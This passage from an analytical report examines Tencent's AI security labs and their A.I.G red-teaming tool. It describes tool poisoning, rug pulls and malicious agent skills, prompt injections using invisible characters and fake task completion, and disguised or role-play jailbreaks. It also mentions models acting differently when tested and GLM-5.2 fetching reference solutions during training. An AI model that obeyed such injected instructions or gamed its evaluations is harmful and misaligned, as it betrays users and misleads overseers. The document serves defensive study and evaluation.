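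MITRE was still updating its matrix in 2026. Tencent called its own an "ongoing project", but the text on GitHub still describes the AI of 2020. Someone protecting a chatbot today would learn little from it about jailbreaks or prompt injection, but its advice on model files and open control panels remains useful.

### The 2024 report on safety and ethics

In January 2024 Tencent published a report on large models that covered more than attacks. The main author was Tencent Research Institute, which studies policy and the social effects of technology. According to ChinAI's *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report* (2024), the co-authors were a school of Tsinghua University, a laboratory at Zhejiang University, the Hunyuan team and Zhuque. The report is one of the clearest signs that Zhuque has worked with the developers of Tencent's own models, although writing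 a report together involves much less collaboration than testing a model together.

Because *anquan* can mean either, Jeff Ding, who writes ChinAI, put "Security" in that headline and "Safety" in the link below it.

Anderson (2024), in *Tencent Report*, summarised its aim as making models secure, ethical and aligned with human values. Yet Anderson's summary begins with protecting a model's source code, the company's other assets and its development environments. These protections mainly address risks to the developer. A thief who copied the code would harm Tencent but might not harm anyone else.

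The report also drew attention to a list of ten serious vulnerabilities in applications built on language models, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an international group of security specialists, compiles the list. The 2023 edition begins with prompt injection, in which it includes jailbreaks. It also lists leaks of sensitive information and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more permissions than its task requires. For example, an assistant that only needs to read a calendar should not be able to delete emails.

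CAICT's 2025 report on AI governance cited the same list, so Tencent was using a reference that government researchers in China also accepted. The list is a practical checklist for people who build products and was not designed for severe harms. A model could pass every item and still be good at planning a cyberattack for a user.

The report did address value alignment, as indicated by the headline of Ding (2024), *Tencent Res. Institute Tackles Value Alignment in Large Model Security & Ethics*. Alignment means making a model's aims and behaviour match what people want. The term can cover teaching a chatbot to be polite, which is a normal part of developing one. It can also cover making sure that a system more capable than its supervisors would still accept correction, which is an unsolved research problem. A section on alignment may deal only with the first kind of work.

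An October 2026 search of press reports, ChinAI and Zhuque's site found summaries of the 2024 report, but neither its full text nor a later edition. The summaries do not describe how Tencent tests models, give any test results or mention catastrophic risk. The full report may well cover some of this, particularly as the Hunyuan team helped write it.

### Alignment as a selling point

Tencent returned to the subject in July 2024 with a report on trends in large models, *2024大模型十大趋势* (2024). Its editorial board included Si Xiao, a Tencent vice-president and the head of Tencent Research Institute, along with managers from Tencent Cloud and a professor from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Nine of the report's ten trends concern computing power, reasoning, games, robots and other opportunities. The tenth is human-machine alignment, which gets three pages, about as many as most of the others.

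The report presents alignment as an important competitive strength for large-model products and as relevant to the future of artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of mental work. The commercial argument is right but incomplete. Customers notice when a chatbot insults them or ignores their instructions, so a company that fixes these problems will probably sell more.

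Market pressure to make models safe is much weaker for rare and severe harms. A customer who uses a model to write marketing copy will never find out whether it would help somebody grow a dangerous virus, so they have no reason to pay more for a model that wouldn't. Most of the people at risk from such harms are not customers, and safety depends on regulation or on the developer choosing to test for the danger.

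### From chatbots to agents

The newer publications come from the security labs and focus on products already in use. *Time for an AI Health Check* (Tencent Zhuque Lab, September 2025) names three main risks: jailbreaks, flaws in AI infrastructure, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The lab counted more than 700 papers related to jailbreak attacks by July 2025.

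MCP was new to the list because it had only become popular that year. Later that month, the lab published a ranking of the ten most common MCP flaws, compiled by scanning thousands of projects from public marketplaces and Tencent's own businesses. According to Tencent Zhuque Lab's *All Articles*, the scan found more than 4,000 problems. That total combines Tencent's projects with other people's, and one badly written project may account for dozens of findings, so the figure does not show what share of projects were unsafe.

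In 2026 the lab turned to agent skills, which are packages of instructions and small programs that an agent uses to do a particular task. Someone who wants an agent to make animated pictures can download a skill for it, much as people install apps on a phone. In January, Zhuque described how a skill that looks like a picture maker or a calculator could steal access keys, lock the user's files for ransom or let an outsider control the machine. Traditional security software has trouble with such skills because the attack may be a paragraph of plain English instructions to the agent.

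By April the lab had scanned more than 50,000 skills on ClawHub, a library of skills for OpenClaw, and found known malicious samples as well as newer ones that were much harder to notice. The Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, which is also named in the 2020 matrix, worked with Zhuque on SkillTrustBench, a standard test of the safety of skills. Xuanwu studied similar problems at the time in its paper on ghost dependencies and its white paper on the browsers that chatbots use.

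Zhuque also tested whether prompt injections could take over DeepSeek Harness, software that connects models to tools. It reports 14,560 runs, with high success rates for three kinds of attack. One hides instructions in characters that people can't see. Another, fake completion, typically makes it look as if the agent has finished the user's task, then supplies the attacker's task as the next one. The third puts the instructions in a skill.

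These tests are much closer than the matrix to what can go wrong with current AI products, but they still assume that an outsider causes the harm. In the January article, *When AI Learns to Backstab*, the betrayal comes from whoever wrote the malicious skill, not from a model that deceives its users. A backdoor is a closer parallel to that kind of deception, because a model with one behaves well until it meets a hidden trigger, and testers who don't know the trigger may never see the bad behaviour. The 2020 matrix explains backdoors at length, but as something an attacker plants, and it does not consider whether a model could learn to behave better when it recognises a test.

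The search found no publication in which Tencent's Xuanwu or Zhuque lab assesses the risk of someone using Tencent's own models for cyberattacks. Xuanwu has measured how well its Atuin system, which runs on another company's language model, handles a standard set of software flaws. Zhuque uses a group of AI agents to look for flaws in OpenClaw and Linux. Both labs present these systems as tools for defenders, which they are, but the results are also evidence of what a criminal with similar software could do.

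The table shows how each document treats seven risks. "Measured" means the document reports a test, and "discussed" means it describes the risk without one. "Absent" is used only for the matrix, whose text is public. "Not found" means the October 2026 search found no mention, which is weaker evidence that the document omits the risk.

| Risk | *AISecMatrix* (about 2020) | Safety and ethics report (2024) | Zhuque's articles (2025–26) | Xuanwu's two papers (2026) |
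|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Absent | Discussed, through OWASP's list | Discussed | Not found |
| Data leakage | Discussed | Discussed | Discussed | Discussed |
| Harmful content | Absent | Not found | Discussed, as a result of jailbreaks | Not found |
| Agent misuse | Absent | Discussed, as "excessive agency" | Measured | Measured, for unsafe choices of packages |
| Biological and cyber misuse | Absent | Not found | Not found as a risk | Not found as a risk |
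| Deception by the model | Absent | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Loss of control | Absent | Not found, though it covers alignment | Not found | Not found |

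## How do Zhuque's tools test models and agents?

Zhuque has built much of its knowledge of attacks into A.I.G, its free red-teaming program. When Tencent Zhuque Lab presented it in September 2025, A.I.G could scan servers for known flaws, audit MCP servers (the programs that offer tools to a model) and try to jailbreak a model. Zhuque has since added tests of agents and their skills. The project's GitHub page, Tencent's *A.I.G*, includes Keen Lab in its thanks to contributors. This is one of the few documented links between Zhuque and Keen, Tencent's car-hacking lab.

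### One kind of test for each layer

Yang and colleagues divide an AI agent into four layers and argue that each needs its own kind of test, because different faults show up in different ways. A version number can reveal an outdated server, but finding a malicious tool requires understanding what its code does. Testers have to talk to an agent to see whether it gives away passwords, and they need many jailbreak attempts to measure how well a model resists them.

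The researchers recommend the simplest test that can produce the necessary evidence. For example, a simple rule can spot an old version number. A language model could too, but it would be slower and might give a different answer the next time.

This idea is sensible, but Yang and colleagues don't test it by trying several methods on the same layer. Real attacks can also cross layers. A hidden instruction might make the model misuse a tool, and a flaw in that tool might give the attacker access to the server. A.I.G tests these steps separately, and Yang and colleagues leave linking the layers to future work.

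### Matching known flaws

In an infrastructure scan, A.I.G sends requests to one or more network addresses and compares the replies with 107 "fingerprint" rules, which recognise a product by details such as its page title or icon. It usually finds the version with another request. It then checks the product and version against 1,443 vulnerability rules for 75 products. These figures come from the June 2026 technical report. The GitHub page gave more than 100 products and more than 1,600 known flaws that month, so the two sources may count differently.

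A.I.G converts the many version formats used by AI software into plain version numbers, which can cause mistakes. It turns 1.0.0rc1, a trial release that precedes 1.0.0, into 1.0.0. If the developers fixed a flaw between the two, A.I.G would wrongly treat the trial release as safe. It also ranks any copy labelled "latest" above every numbered version, even though the owner may have downloaded it a year ago. Yang and colleagues discuss neither problem.

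When A.I.G can't find a product's version, it reports every flaw it has on record for that product. A fully updated server that hides its version would look as vulnerable as one that has never been updated. The researchers chose this so that the scan would miss less, but it fits badly with their claim of "near-zero false positives" for this layer, and they give no measured error rate.

A.I.G distinguishes findings by how certain they are. It confirms some directly, for instance by fetching a settings file that should be private. It infers others from the product's version, and 87 of its rules need only the product's name. However, the overall score depends on how severe the findings are, so a user who looks only at the score can't tell whether a finding was confirmed or inferred.

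### Auditing MCP servers

Rules can't find a flaw that nobody has recorded, and the newest attacks on agents may involve no faulty code at all. An MCP server gives the model a plain-language description of each tool, which the model tends to trust. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MCPGuard*, a survey by researchers from Peking University and A.I.G's developers, explain three attacks that exploit this trust:

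- In tool poisoning, an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. In an example from the security company Invariant Labs, a tool that supplied a fact of the day also sent the user's WhatsApp chats to an attacker.
- In tool shadowing, a malicious tool takes the name of a legitimate one, or its description changes how the model uses other tools.
- In a rug pull, a server behaves well until people rely on it, and then its owner quietly makes it malicious.

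A.I.G has a language model read the server's code. The model works out what the project does, looks for flaws, then reviews its own findings and removes mistakes. It follows written instructions for ten kinds of flaw. Much of the instructions for each kind covers what not to report, because Yang and colleagues found that language models' main fault as auditors is reporting too much.

If the code isn't available, A.I.G can connect to the running server, read the tool descriptions and call the tools with test inputs. A.I.G counts only the tool's reply as evidence, because it wrote the malicious input itself. This method can miss a rug pull. Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Top 10 MCP vulnerabilities of 2025* (2025) describes a weather tool that works normally three times and then starts collecting and sending out system settings. Three test calls would reveal nothing, though an auditor reading the code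 would probably notice that the tool counts its calls.

A malicious server's code can also include text meant to trick the auditor, such as a note that the scan is finished. A.I.G's instructions tell the model to treat everything it reads as data, and the surrounding program doesn't let that text add tasks or end the scan. Yang and colleagues don't report how often these defences work. The omission matters because Zhuque had high success rates when it used hidden instructions against DeepSeek Harness.

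They also give no error rate for the MCP audits, which is another reason to be cautious about the 4,000 problems that Zhuque's 2025 scan found. The scan was automatic, and the lab describes no manual check of the findings. Six of the ten most common types are ordinary software flaws, such as passwords left in the code or missing logins. The other four are indirect prompt injection, tool poisoning, tool shadowing and rug pulls. How serious some findings are also depends on how the owner uses the software. One of the lab's examples is a tool built to run commands, which is dangerous mainly when the wrong person can reach it.

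Scans by two other companies suggest that many such findings may not matter much. Oliveira and Fiser's *Hunt Them All* analysed more than 19,000 MCP projects and found that only 4.1% of the flaws an AI identified were exploitable. At that rate, about 160 of Zhuque's 4,000 findings would be exploitable. Zhuque's tool may be much more accurate than that, or less, and a flaw that nobody can exploit today may still be worth fixing. VirusTotal (2025), a malware-scanning service, selected 17,845 likely MCP projects for a similar review but paused after a few hundred because its model was raising so many issues.

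The outside paper *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* lists a Tencent tool from 2025, presumably A.I.G, among scanners that rely largely on detecting prompt injections. The 2026 report describes a broader audit that also follows data through the code. Zhuque may have improved the tool, but without error rates for either version, outsiders can't tell by how much.

### Auditing skills

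Agent skills pose a similar problem, because the same action can be harmless in one skill and malicious in another. Reading a file of passwords is normal for a skill that manages settings but suspicious for one that makes pictures. A.I.G therefore has a language model compare what a skill does with its stated purpose. The model reads the skill's files without running them and classifies the skill as normal, suspicious or malicious.

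This is the only part of A.I.G for which Yang and colleagues publish measured results. They used SkillTrustBench, which contains 5,520 skills selected from 62,652 on public marketplaces. According to Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard*, the scores come from a subset of 556 skills, of which 285 are malicious, 105 suspicious and 166 normal. The researchers ran the same scanner with nine different language models and ranked them by F1, which combines two measures:

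precision = harmful skills flagged ÷ all skills flagged

recall = harmful skills flagged ÷ all harmful skills

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The counts below are calculated from the published rates. Those rates give whole numbers of skills only if "harmful" includes the suspicious ones, which makes 390 harmful skills.

| Language model inside A.I.G | F1 | Harmful skills missed (of 390) | Normal skills flagged (of 166) |
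|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.985 | 1 | 11 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.984 | 1 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.979 | 14 | 2 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.978 | 13 | 4 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 0.974 | 15 | 5 |
| Hy3 Preview | 0.971 | 17 | 5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.962 | 20 | 9 |
| Mimo v2.5 | 0.960 | 20 | 11 |
| GPT 5.5 | 0.957 | 4 | 31 |

These are good results, but 70% of the skills in the test were harmful. The share is probably far lower in a real marketplace, which makes false alarms matter more. If 100 of 10,000 skills were harmful, A.I.G with Claude Opus 4.6 would catch nearly all 100 but also flag about 656 of the 9,900 normal ones, so only 13% of its alarms would be right. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it would catch about 96 and wrongly flag about 119, so 45% of its alarms would be right. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which came third in the test, could therefore be the best choice for a marketplace, though two false alarms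 among 166 normal skills are too few to be sure.

Hy3 Preview, from Tencent's own Hy family, came sixth. Its score measures how well it judges other people's skills, not how safe the model itself is.

In August 2026 the public leaderboard listed exactly the same four figures for DeepSeek v4 Flash that the technical report lists for Claude Opus 4.6. At least one of the two tables is probably wrong, so the model names in the ranking need checking.

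The report's table compares language models but includes no rival scanners. *SkillSentry* (2026) tested other scanners based on language models and agents on SkillTrustBench and found that they wrongly flagged 43% to 54% of normal skills. A.I.G's rates in the report ranged from 1% to 19%. This comparison is rough because the two tests may not have used the same skills.

Zhuque also had an advantage on this test because it helped create the benchmark. The lab improves its scanner by collecting the scanner's mistakes and adjusting its instructions, and Yang and colleagues don't say whether any of those mistakes involved benchmark skills. If any did, the scores would be too high. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), which combines skills from 13 sources, found that detectors did much worse on skills from sources that were new to them.

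### Testing an agent in conversation

Someone testing a finished agent, such as a customer-service bot, often can't see its code. A.I.G therefore has a language model talk to the agent as a hostile user would. It first finds out what the agent can do. Four testers then work in parallel, looking for leaks of private information, misuse of tools, obedience to instructions hidden in documents, and unauthorized access. Each begins with an ordinary question and tries something more devious only after a refusal. AppSec Santa, a directory of security tools, lists ten such tests in a later release of A.I.G.

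The best of these tests require no judgment. To see whether an agent will fetch an address it shouldn't, the tester places a secret code word there and reports a flaw only if the agent repeats it. Access to other people's data is harder to test. If a bot shows someone else's order, the tester must check whether the user was entitled to see it and whether the order exists, because language models sometimes make things up.

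Every message to an agent costs money, so A.I.G limits how many it sends. If the agent doesn't seem to have a certain tool, the tester sends at most one mild question about it. An agent that doesn't reveal its tools may therefore get an easier test. The tester also stops looking for a type of problem once it has found one example. One example is enough for a developer who wants to fix the problem, but it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. Yang and colleagues publish no results from testing an actual agent.

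### The attack success rate

In the jailbreak test, one model prepares the attacks, a second is the target and a third judges the target's replies. The harmful requests come from sixteen collections with 7,248 prompts in total, and A.I.G has more than 26 ways of altering them. Some disguise the words, for instance by encoding or splitting them. Others put the request into a role-play or claim special authority. The most elaborate spread the attack over a whole conversation, or keep trying variations until one succeeds.

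Disguised requests can work because developers mostly use plain text when they train models to refuse. Tencent Zhuque Lab also blames the small filter models that many companies use to check requests. A filter may fail to decipher a question that the larger model behind it can understand.

The attack success rate measures how often such attacks work. It can be the share of attempts that succeed, or the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeds, and the difference is large. Suppose each attempt at one request has a 2% chance of working, and the attempts are independent. Then the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is:

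1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

A tester who counts attempts would report a 2% success rate, while one who counts requests would report about 87%. Both figures would be correct, but the 87% matters more for a request that could do serious harm, because an attacker who keeps trying needs only one success.

However, real attempts are rarely independent. The target might always answer 2% of the requests and never answer the rest. The success rate per attempt would also be 2%, but repeating each request 100 times would still unlock only 2% of them. A tester can tell the two cases apart only by repeating the same requests and keeping the results for each one.

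An overall rate can also hide the worst failures. Of the 7,248 prompts, 3,030 come from one collection and only 116 from the one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If every prompt counted equally, failing all 116 would add only 1.6 percentage points to a model's overall rate. Developers can catch such failures by looking at each kind of harm separately in A.I.G's report.

Yang and colleagues say that the success rate can be used to compare models directly. This is true only if the requests, attacks, number of attempts and judge are the same for each model. They publish no success rate for any model, including Hunyuan.

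### Who decides that an attack worked?

A.I.G leaves this decision to a language model. It has a general judge for jailbreaks and specialised ones for harms such as misinformation or leaks of personal data. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *A.S.E*, a paper on the security of AI-written code, that such verdicts depend heavily on the wording of the judge's instructions, the model's version and chance.

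A judge may count a reply with useless instructions as a jailbreak because it sounds helpful, or miss a harmful reply that the target wrote in code. One of A.I.G's methods tries many scrambled versions of a request and counts the first one the target doesn't refuse as a success. But the target may have misunderstood the scrambled text and answered a harmless question.

When real jailbreaks are rare, even a fairly good judge can badly distort the result. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and the judge misses 10% of the successes and wrongly counts 3% of the failures as successes. It would report 18 real jailbreaks and about 29 false ones, a success rate of 4.7% instead of 2%. A person could find the false ones by reading those 47 replies, but would have to read the other 953 to find the two that the judge missed. Yang and colleagues don't report comparing their judges with human readers.

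### Does AI write secure code?

Lian and colleagues built A.S.E (AI Code Generation Security Evaluation), which uses automatic rules instead of a language model to judge the code that models write. The team came from Tencent, Peking University and six other institutions, and the paper doesn't say which Tencent lab took part. They started with 40 real open-source projects, mostly websites, that each had a publicly known flaw. To stop models from relying on memory, they also made 80 altered copies, for example by renaming parts of the code. For each of the 120 tasks, they deleted the flawed lines, asked a model to fill the gap, and checked the result with rules written for that flaw.

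The security score is the share of tests in which the new code set off fewer alarms than the original. Quality is the share in which the code fitted into the project and passed basic checks, and stability measures how similar the results were over three runs. The overall score, out of 100, is:

0.6 × security + 0.3 × quality + 0.1 × stability

Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first of 26 models with a score of 63.01, although the paper's introduction gives its score as 52.79. No model scored above 50 for security. Tencent's Hunyuan-T1 ranked 21st with 21.92.

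Hunyuan-T1's low rank probably has more to do with its ability to edit projects than with security. It scored 20.21 for quality, so about four-fifths of its answers didn't fit into the project or failed the basic checks. Its security score was 15.57, which suggests that about three-quarters of the rest also reduced the alarms. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share was about half. This comparison may overstate Hunyuan-T1's security, because the tasks it completed may have been the easier ones.

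OpenAI's o3 came last, scoring 0.36 for both security and quality, although Lian and colleagues note that it does well on another test of code security. Stability accounted for 9.89 of its 10.22 points because the model failed in almost the same way every time.

The test also has gaps that could raise a model's score by accident. Reducing the alarms from three to one counts as a full success, although a flaw may remain. The test never runs the finished program, so code that did nothing might remove the flaw and get full marks. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is of little use for judging current ones.

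### What a clean result is worth

A failed test is usually more informative than a pass. If A.I.G gets an agent to repeat a secret code word, the developer has a record of the conversation and can repair the fault. Running the same tests after every change is also an easy way to notice when an old problem has come back.

Whether a malicious skill passes a scan depends heavily on the scanner. *AgentTrap* (2026) ran six scanners, not including A.I.G, on 91 malicious skills before installation. One flagged 80, four flagged between 26 and 50, and VirusTotal flagged none.

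Even a perfect scan of one skill can't show what it will do alongside others. A skill that reads private files and a skill that posts text online may each be harmless alone but together could publish the user's secrets. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) notes that SkillTrustBench contains no cases involving several skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) similarly argues that trust in a skill depends on its purpose, the permissions it requests and the setting where the agent works.

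How much a passed jailbreak test shows depends on the number of attempts. If 2% of independent attempts succeed against a model, it still has a 13% chance of passing a test of 100. After 100 failed attempts, a tester can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 3%, and lowering that limit to 0.3% takes about 1,000 failed attempts. These limits apply only to the attacks in the test. A.I.G's attacks are public, so a developer could train a model to refuse exactly those and raise its score without making it safer against new attacks, much as Sharma's team at CAAD gained accuracy by expecting its own jigsaw patterns.

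A.I.G's jailbreak test also shows whether a model answers a dangerous question, but not whether the answer would help anyone carry out an attack. A model that recognised the well-known test questions might behave better during the test than with real users, and A.I.G has no published method for detecting this.

A.I.G itself has no login, and Tencent warns users not to put it on a public network. Its settings can hold access keys for the models it tests, so a company that ignored the warning could expose those keys to strangers.

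## How well do the labs' AI systems find software flaws?

A.I.G mostly looks for known kinds of flaw, but Zhuque and Xuanwu have also built agents that search software for new flaws. Zhuque began work on its agent, Blue Team Bot, in 2023. "Blue team" usually means the defenders in English, but in Chinese exercises the blue team plays the attacker. Xuanwu's agent is called Atuin, a name the lab also uses for its software catalogue.

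### A model and the program around it

Both systems combine a language model with tools for reading code, running programs and studying crashes. A controlling program, often called a harness, divides the work among several agents and tracks what they have tried. Each system then checks whether a suspected flaw is real.

Tencent Xuanwu Lab describes a system in which a manager agent records which ideas have failed and what evidence is missing, then gives each stage to a subagent with suitable skills. One might look for the cause of a flaw while another builds an input that triggers it. The subagents keep to-do lists and follow written procedures based on how human experts work. If one stalls or drifts, the controlling program reminds it of the procedure. Otherwise, an agent working for hours can easily end up investigating a nearby crash unrelated to its task.

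Verification matters because language models tend to report too many flaws, as they did in A.I.G's audits. Some flaws are easy to confirm because the right input crashes the program. A missing permission check is harder to confirm because the program keeps running normally, and somebody has to decide what it should have done.

Tencent Zhuque Lab describes its bot more briefly and doesn't name the language model it uses. Over four versions, the bot grew from a single agent into a group of agents that organise their own work. To look for flaws in Linux, the lab combined the agents with fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs until one makes it fail. People still choose the targets and decide which results to report.

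### Zhuque's 33 zero-days

In April 2026 Zhuque credited the bot with 33 zero-days, flaws that the software's makers did not know about, and rated 17 of them critical or high-risk. The 18 in OpenClaw all came from following one type of protection through the code. That is a sensible method, but it means the 33 finds are not independent successes.

Outsiders have confirmed that several of the flaws are real. The OpenClaw developers' advisory, in OSV's *GHSA-jccr-rrw2-vc8h* (2026), credits a Zhuque researcher with reporting the leak of environment variables and gives the flaw a score of 7.7. The Langflow advisory, which also appears in Corgea's *Langflow has Authenticated Code Execution in Agentic Assistant Validation*, credits another Zhuque employee. Neither mentions the bot. The fix for a flaw in Linux's Bluetooth code, in openEuler's *fixup CVE-2025-39981*, names one person as the reporter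 but no lab. People normally sign such reports even when a program found the flaw, so these credits are consistent with Zhuque's account. They don't show how much the bot did by itself.

Zhuque calls the Bluetooth flaw high-risk, but Red Hat, which sells Linux, rates its severity as medium in *CVE-2025-39981 kernel* (2025).

Zhuque doesn't say how many programs the bot searched, what the search cost or how many false leads people threw out. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) give some of these figures for their own search. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 looked for unknown flaws in 431 open-source projects and caused 56 crashes, from which the researchers confirmed 22 separate zero-days by hand. Zhuque says its bot has also found many flaws in Tencent's business systems, but publishes no numbers for them.

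### The signature flaw in gnark

Atuin's best-documented find is in gnark, a cryptographic library for zero-knowledge proofs. These let people prove something, such as that they have enough money for a payment, without revealing the information behind it. The flaw, CVE-2025-57801, was in how gnark checked digital signatures. For one of the two signature types affected, the check is roughly:

S · B = R + h · A

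S and R are the two parts of the signature, A is the signer's public key, and h is a number computed from R, A and the message. B is a fixed point on a curve, and adding it to itself n times leads back to zero, much as adding twelve hours returns a clock's hand to the same place. So:

(S + n) · B = S · B + n · B = S · B

Anyone with a valid signature can therefore add n to S and get a second signature that also passes, unless the program rejects values of S that are n or greater. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-57801 Detail*, gnark did not reject them before version 0.14.0. A payment system that identified spent money by its signature might have let somebody spend it twice. The record lists a severity score of 8.6, assigned by GitHub rather than NVD.

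In their advisory, reproduced in the public vulnerability database GCVE, the developers credit the Atuin engine by name, along with Xuanwu's AI team and two groups at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. This is better evidence of a machine's contribution than the credits for Zhuque's bot, although the developers don't say who did what. They also report that another person noticed the first fix still accepted an S equal to n.

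### The XBOW tasks

Zhuque also reported that its bot solved 102 of the 104 tasks in a benchmark from XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing. XBOW hired professional testing firms to write small web applications with deliberate flaws. Each application contains a hidden "flag", a piece of text that an attacker can reach only by breaking in, so success is easy to judge.

According to *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024), the solutions to the tasks could not have been in any model's training data when XBOW first used them. XBOW's own system solved 85% of the tasks. The company published them in November 2024, and *XBOW validation benchmarks* (Waisman, 2024) asked AI developers not to train on them. Each task carries a distinctive marker that developers can use to filter it out, but they don't have to. By April 2026 the tasks had been public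 for 17 months, and the model inside Zhuque's bot may well have been trained on them.

Zhuque says its bot beat Shannon, a popular open-source tool, by two tasks. Shannon solved 100 tasks with access to the applications' source code, after its developers had removed comments and file names that gave the answers away. Zhuque doesn't say whether its bot had the code or those hints, so its lead is weak evidence that the bot is better. RedPick's *XBOW CTF Lab* claims that another tool had solved all 104 tasks by 16 March 2026.

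When 0sec (2026) tested the 104 tasks on 7 April, 39 no longer built without repairs, mostly because they relied on software that had moved or disappeared. Zhuque must have repaired some tasks or used older copies, and either could make its test slightly different from everyone else's.

### What CyberGym asks

CyberGym is harder than XBOW's benchmark because it uses real software. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built it from 1,507 flaws in 188 C and C++ projects. Google's fuzzing service had found all of the flaws, and the developers had already fixed them. In the usual version, Level 1, an agent receives the unfixed code and a short description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it.

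The input counts as a success only if it crashes the old version but not the repaired one, which shows that the agent found the right flaw and not a different one nearby. Wang and colleagues note that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report. When they published the benchmark in 2025, the best combinations of agent and model solved about 20% of the tasks.

However, Level 1 does not test whether an agent can find a flaw that nobody has described. An agent running GPT-4.1 solved about 9.4% of the tasks when given a description of the flaw and 3.5% without one. A crash is also only the start of an attack, because to control a computer, an attacker has to turn the crash into a way to run code.

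Atuin solved 1,265 of 1,506 tasks (84.0%) using GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. An earlier run scored 85.1%, but Atuin had received feedback from the repaired versions of some programs, which the rules don't allow. After talking to the CyberGym team, Xuanwu replaced this feedback with an internal reviewer and published both scores.

Xuanwu did not block the internet during the test. It told the agents not to look up known flaws, used other models to review every successful run, and discarded and repeated 127 runs in which an agent had looked something up. Staff then checked 50 of the remaining successes by hand and found no further cases. If those 50 were a random sample, the lab can be 95% confident that it missed lookups in fewer than about 6% of its successes. At 6%, the score would still be about 79%.

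Two weeks later, Tencent Xuanwu Lab's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) reported 84.8% with the newer GLM-5.2 and a network that let the agents reach only approved addresses. Web searches are therefore unlikely to explain much of the earlier result. The restriction was also wise because, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, GLM-5.2 took shortcuts during training, such as fetching reference solutions, more often than GLM-5.1.

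A model can remember answers from its training data even without internet access. All the flaws became public between 2017 and April 2025, and GLM-5.1 is a 2026 model. Wang and colleagues tested four 2025 models for this problem by comparing their success on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, solved 11.9% of the older flaws and 12.5% of the newer ones. None of the four differences was statistically significant, but this is weak evidence about a later model because it may have seen the fix for every flaw in the set. Vals AI tests models on flaws from after CyberGym's period, and running Atuin on those would be a better check.

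An October 2026 search of the labs' sites, vulnerability databases and benchmark pages found no independent rerun of Atuin's CyberGym test or the bot's XBOW test. The CyberGym team's questions improved Xuanwu's result but did not amount to a rerun.

### The same model in different systems

Z.ai's own page for the model, *GLM-5.1*, gives it 68.7% on CyberGym. Z.ai ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Atuin scored 15.3 percentage points more with the same model and cut the share of unsolved tasks from 31.3% to 16.0%, almost half. Other companies report similar effects:

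| Model | System around it | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 68.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | Atuin | 84.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | Atuin | 84.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | NSFOCUS AI | 93.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | Not stated | 84.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | NSFOCUS AI | 95.0% |

The last score for each of the two newer models comes from NSFOCUS, a security company reporting on its own product. The 84.5% comes from Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Atuin, the change from GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.2 added only 13 solved tasks, which could easily be due to chance. *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem*, by another security company, depthfirst, describes an earlier case where a better system reached about 53% when models had seemed to plateau at about 28%.

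The 15.3 points may partly reflect more computing time for Atuin, as well as good design. Tabbit's summary of Z.ai's set-up lists a limit of 250 minutes per task and no web tools, while Xuanwu gives neither a time limit nor a cost for Atuin. This matters less to someone worried about misuse, because an attacker can also pay for more computing time.

Testing a model alone or in a simple agent can therefore understate what it enables. Zhuque goes further, claiming that results from the same model can differ by orders of magnitude depending on the program controlling it. Z.ai's own score put GLM-5.1 about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, at 66.6%. Atuin's score put GLM-5.1 level with Claude Mythos Preview, which had scored 83.1% that April.

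The evidence does not show that GLM-5.1 in Atuin is as dangerous as Mythos Preview. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the newer GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets from a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine towards full control. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. CAISI did not use Atuin, and doing so might have narrowed the gap, but CyberGym's Level 1 may also be too easy to separate the strongest systems. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* argues that it is, and that some of the remaining failures come from mismatches between a flaw's description and its fix, not from weak agents.

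### When a high score is a warning

Tencent's labs published these results as achievements, while Z.ai treated a similar result as a reason for caution. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed the public release of GLM-5.3's weights, the files that let anyone run the model, by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, almost the same as Atuin had scored six weeks earlier with GLM-5.1, which anyone can download.

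To turn their results into a risk evaluation, the labs would need to decide before testing whether a score such as 84% would make Tencent restrict a model or delay its release.

They would also need tasks closer to real harm. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find a flaw, prove it and repair it, using 920 flaws from 139 projects. ExploitBench covers the step from a flaw to a working attack. It would also help to know how much time and money each success takes, and how much more a person with little training can do with the system than without it. Atuin might let a beginner do things they couldn't do before, while it may only make an expert faster.

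A system's skill matters less if its model refuses to attack, so the evaluation has to cover refusals too. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved developing an attack step by step. People who run an open model on their own computers can also remove its refusals.

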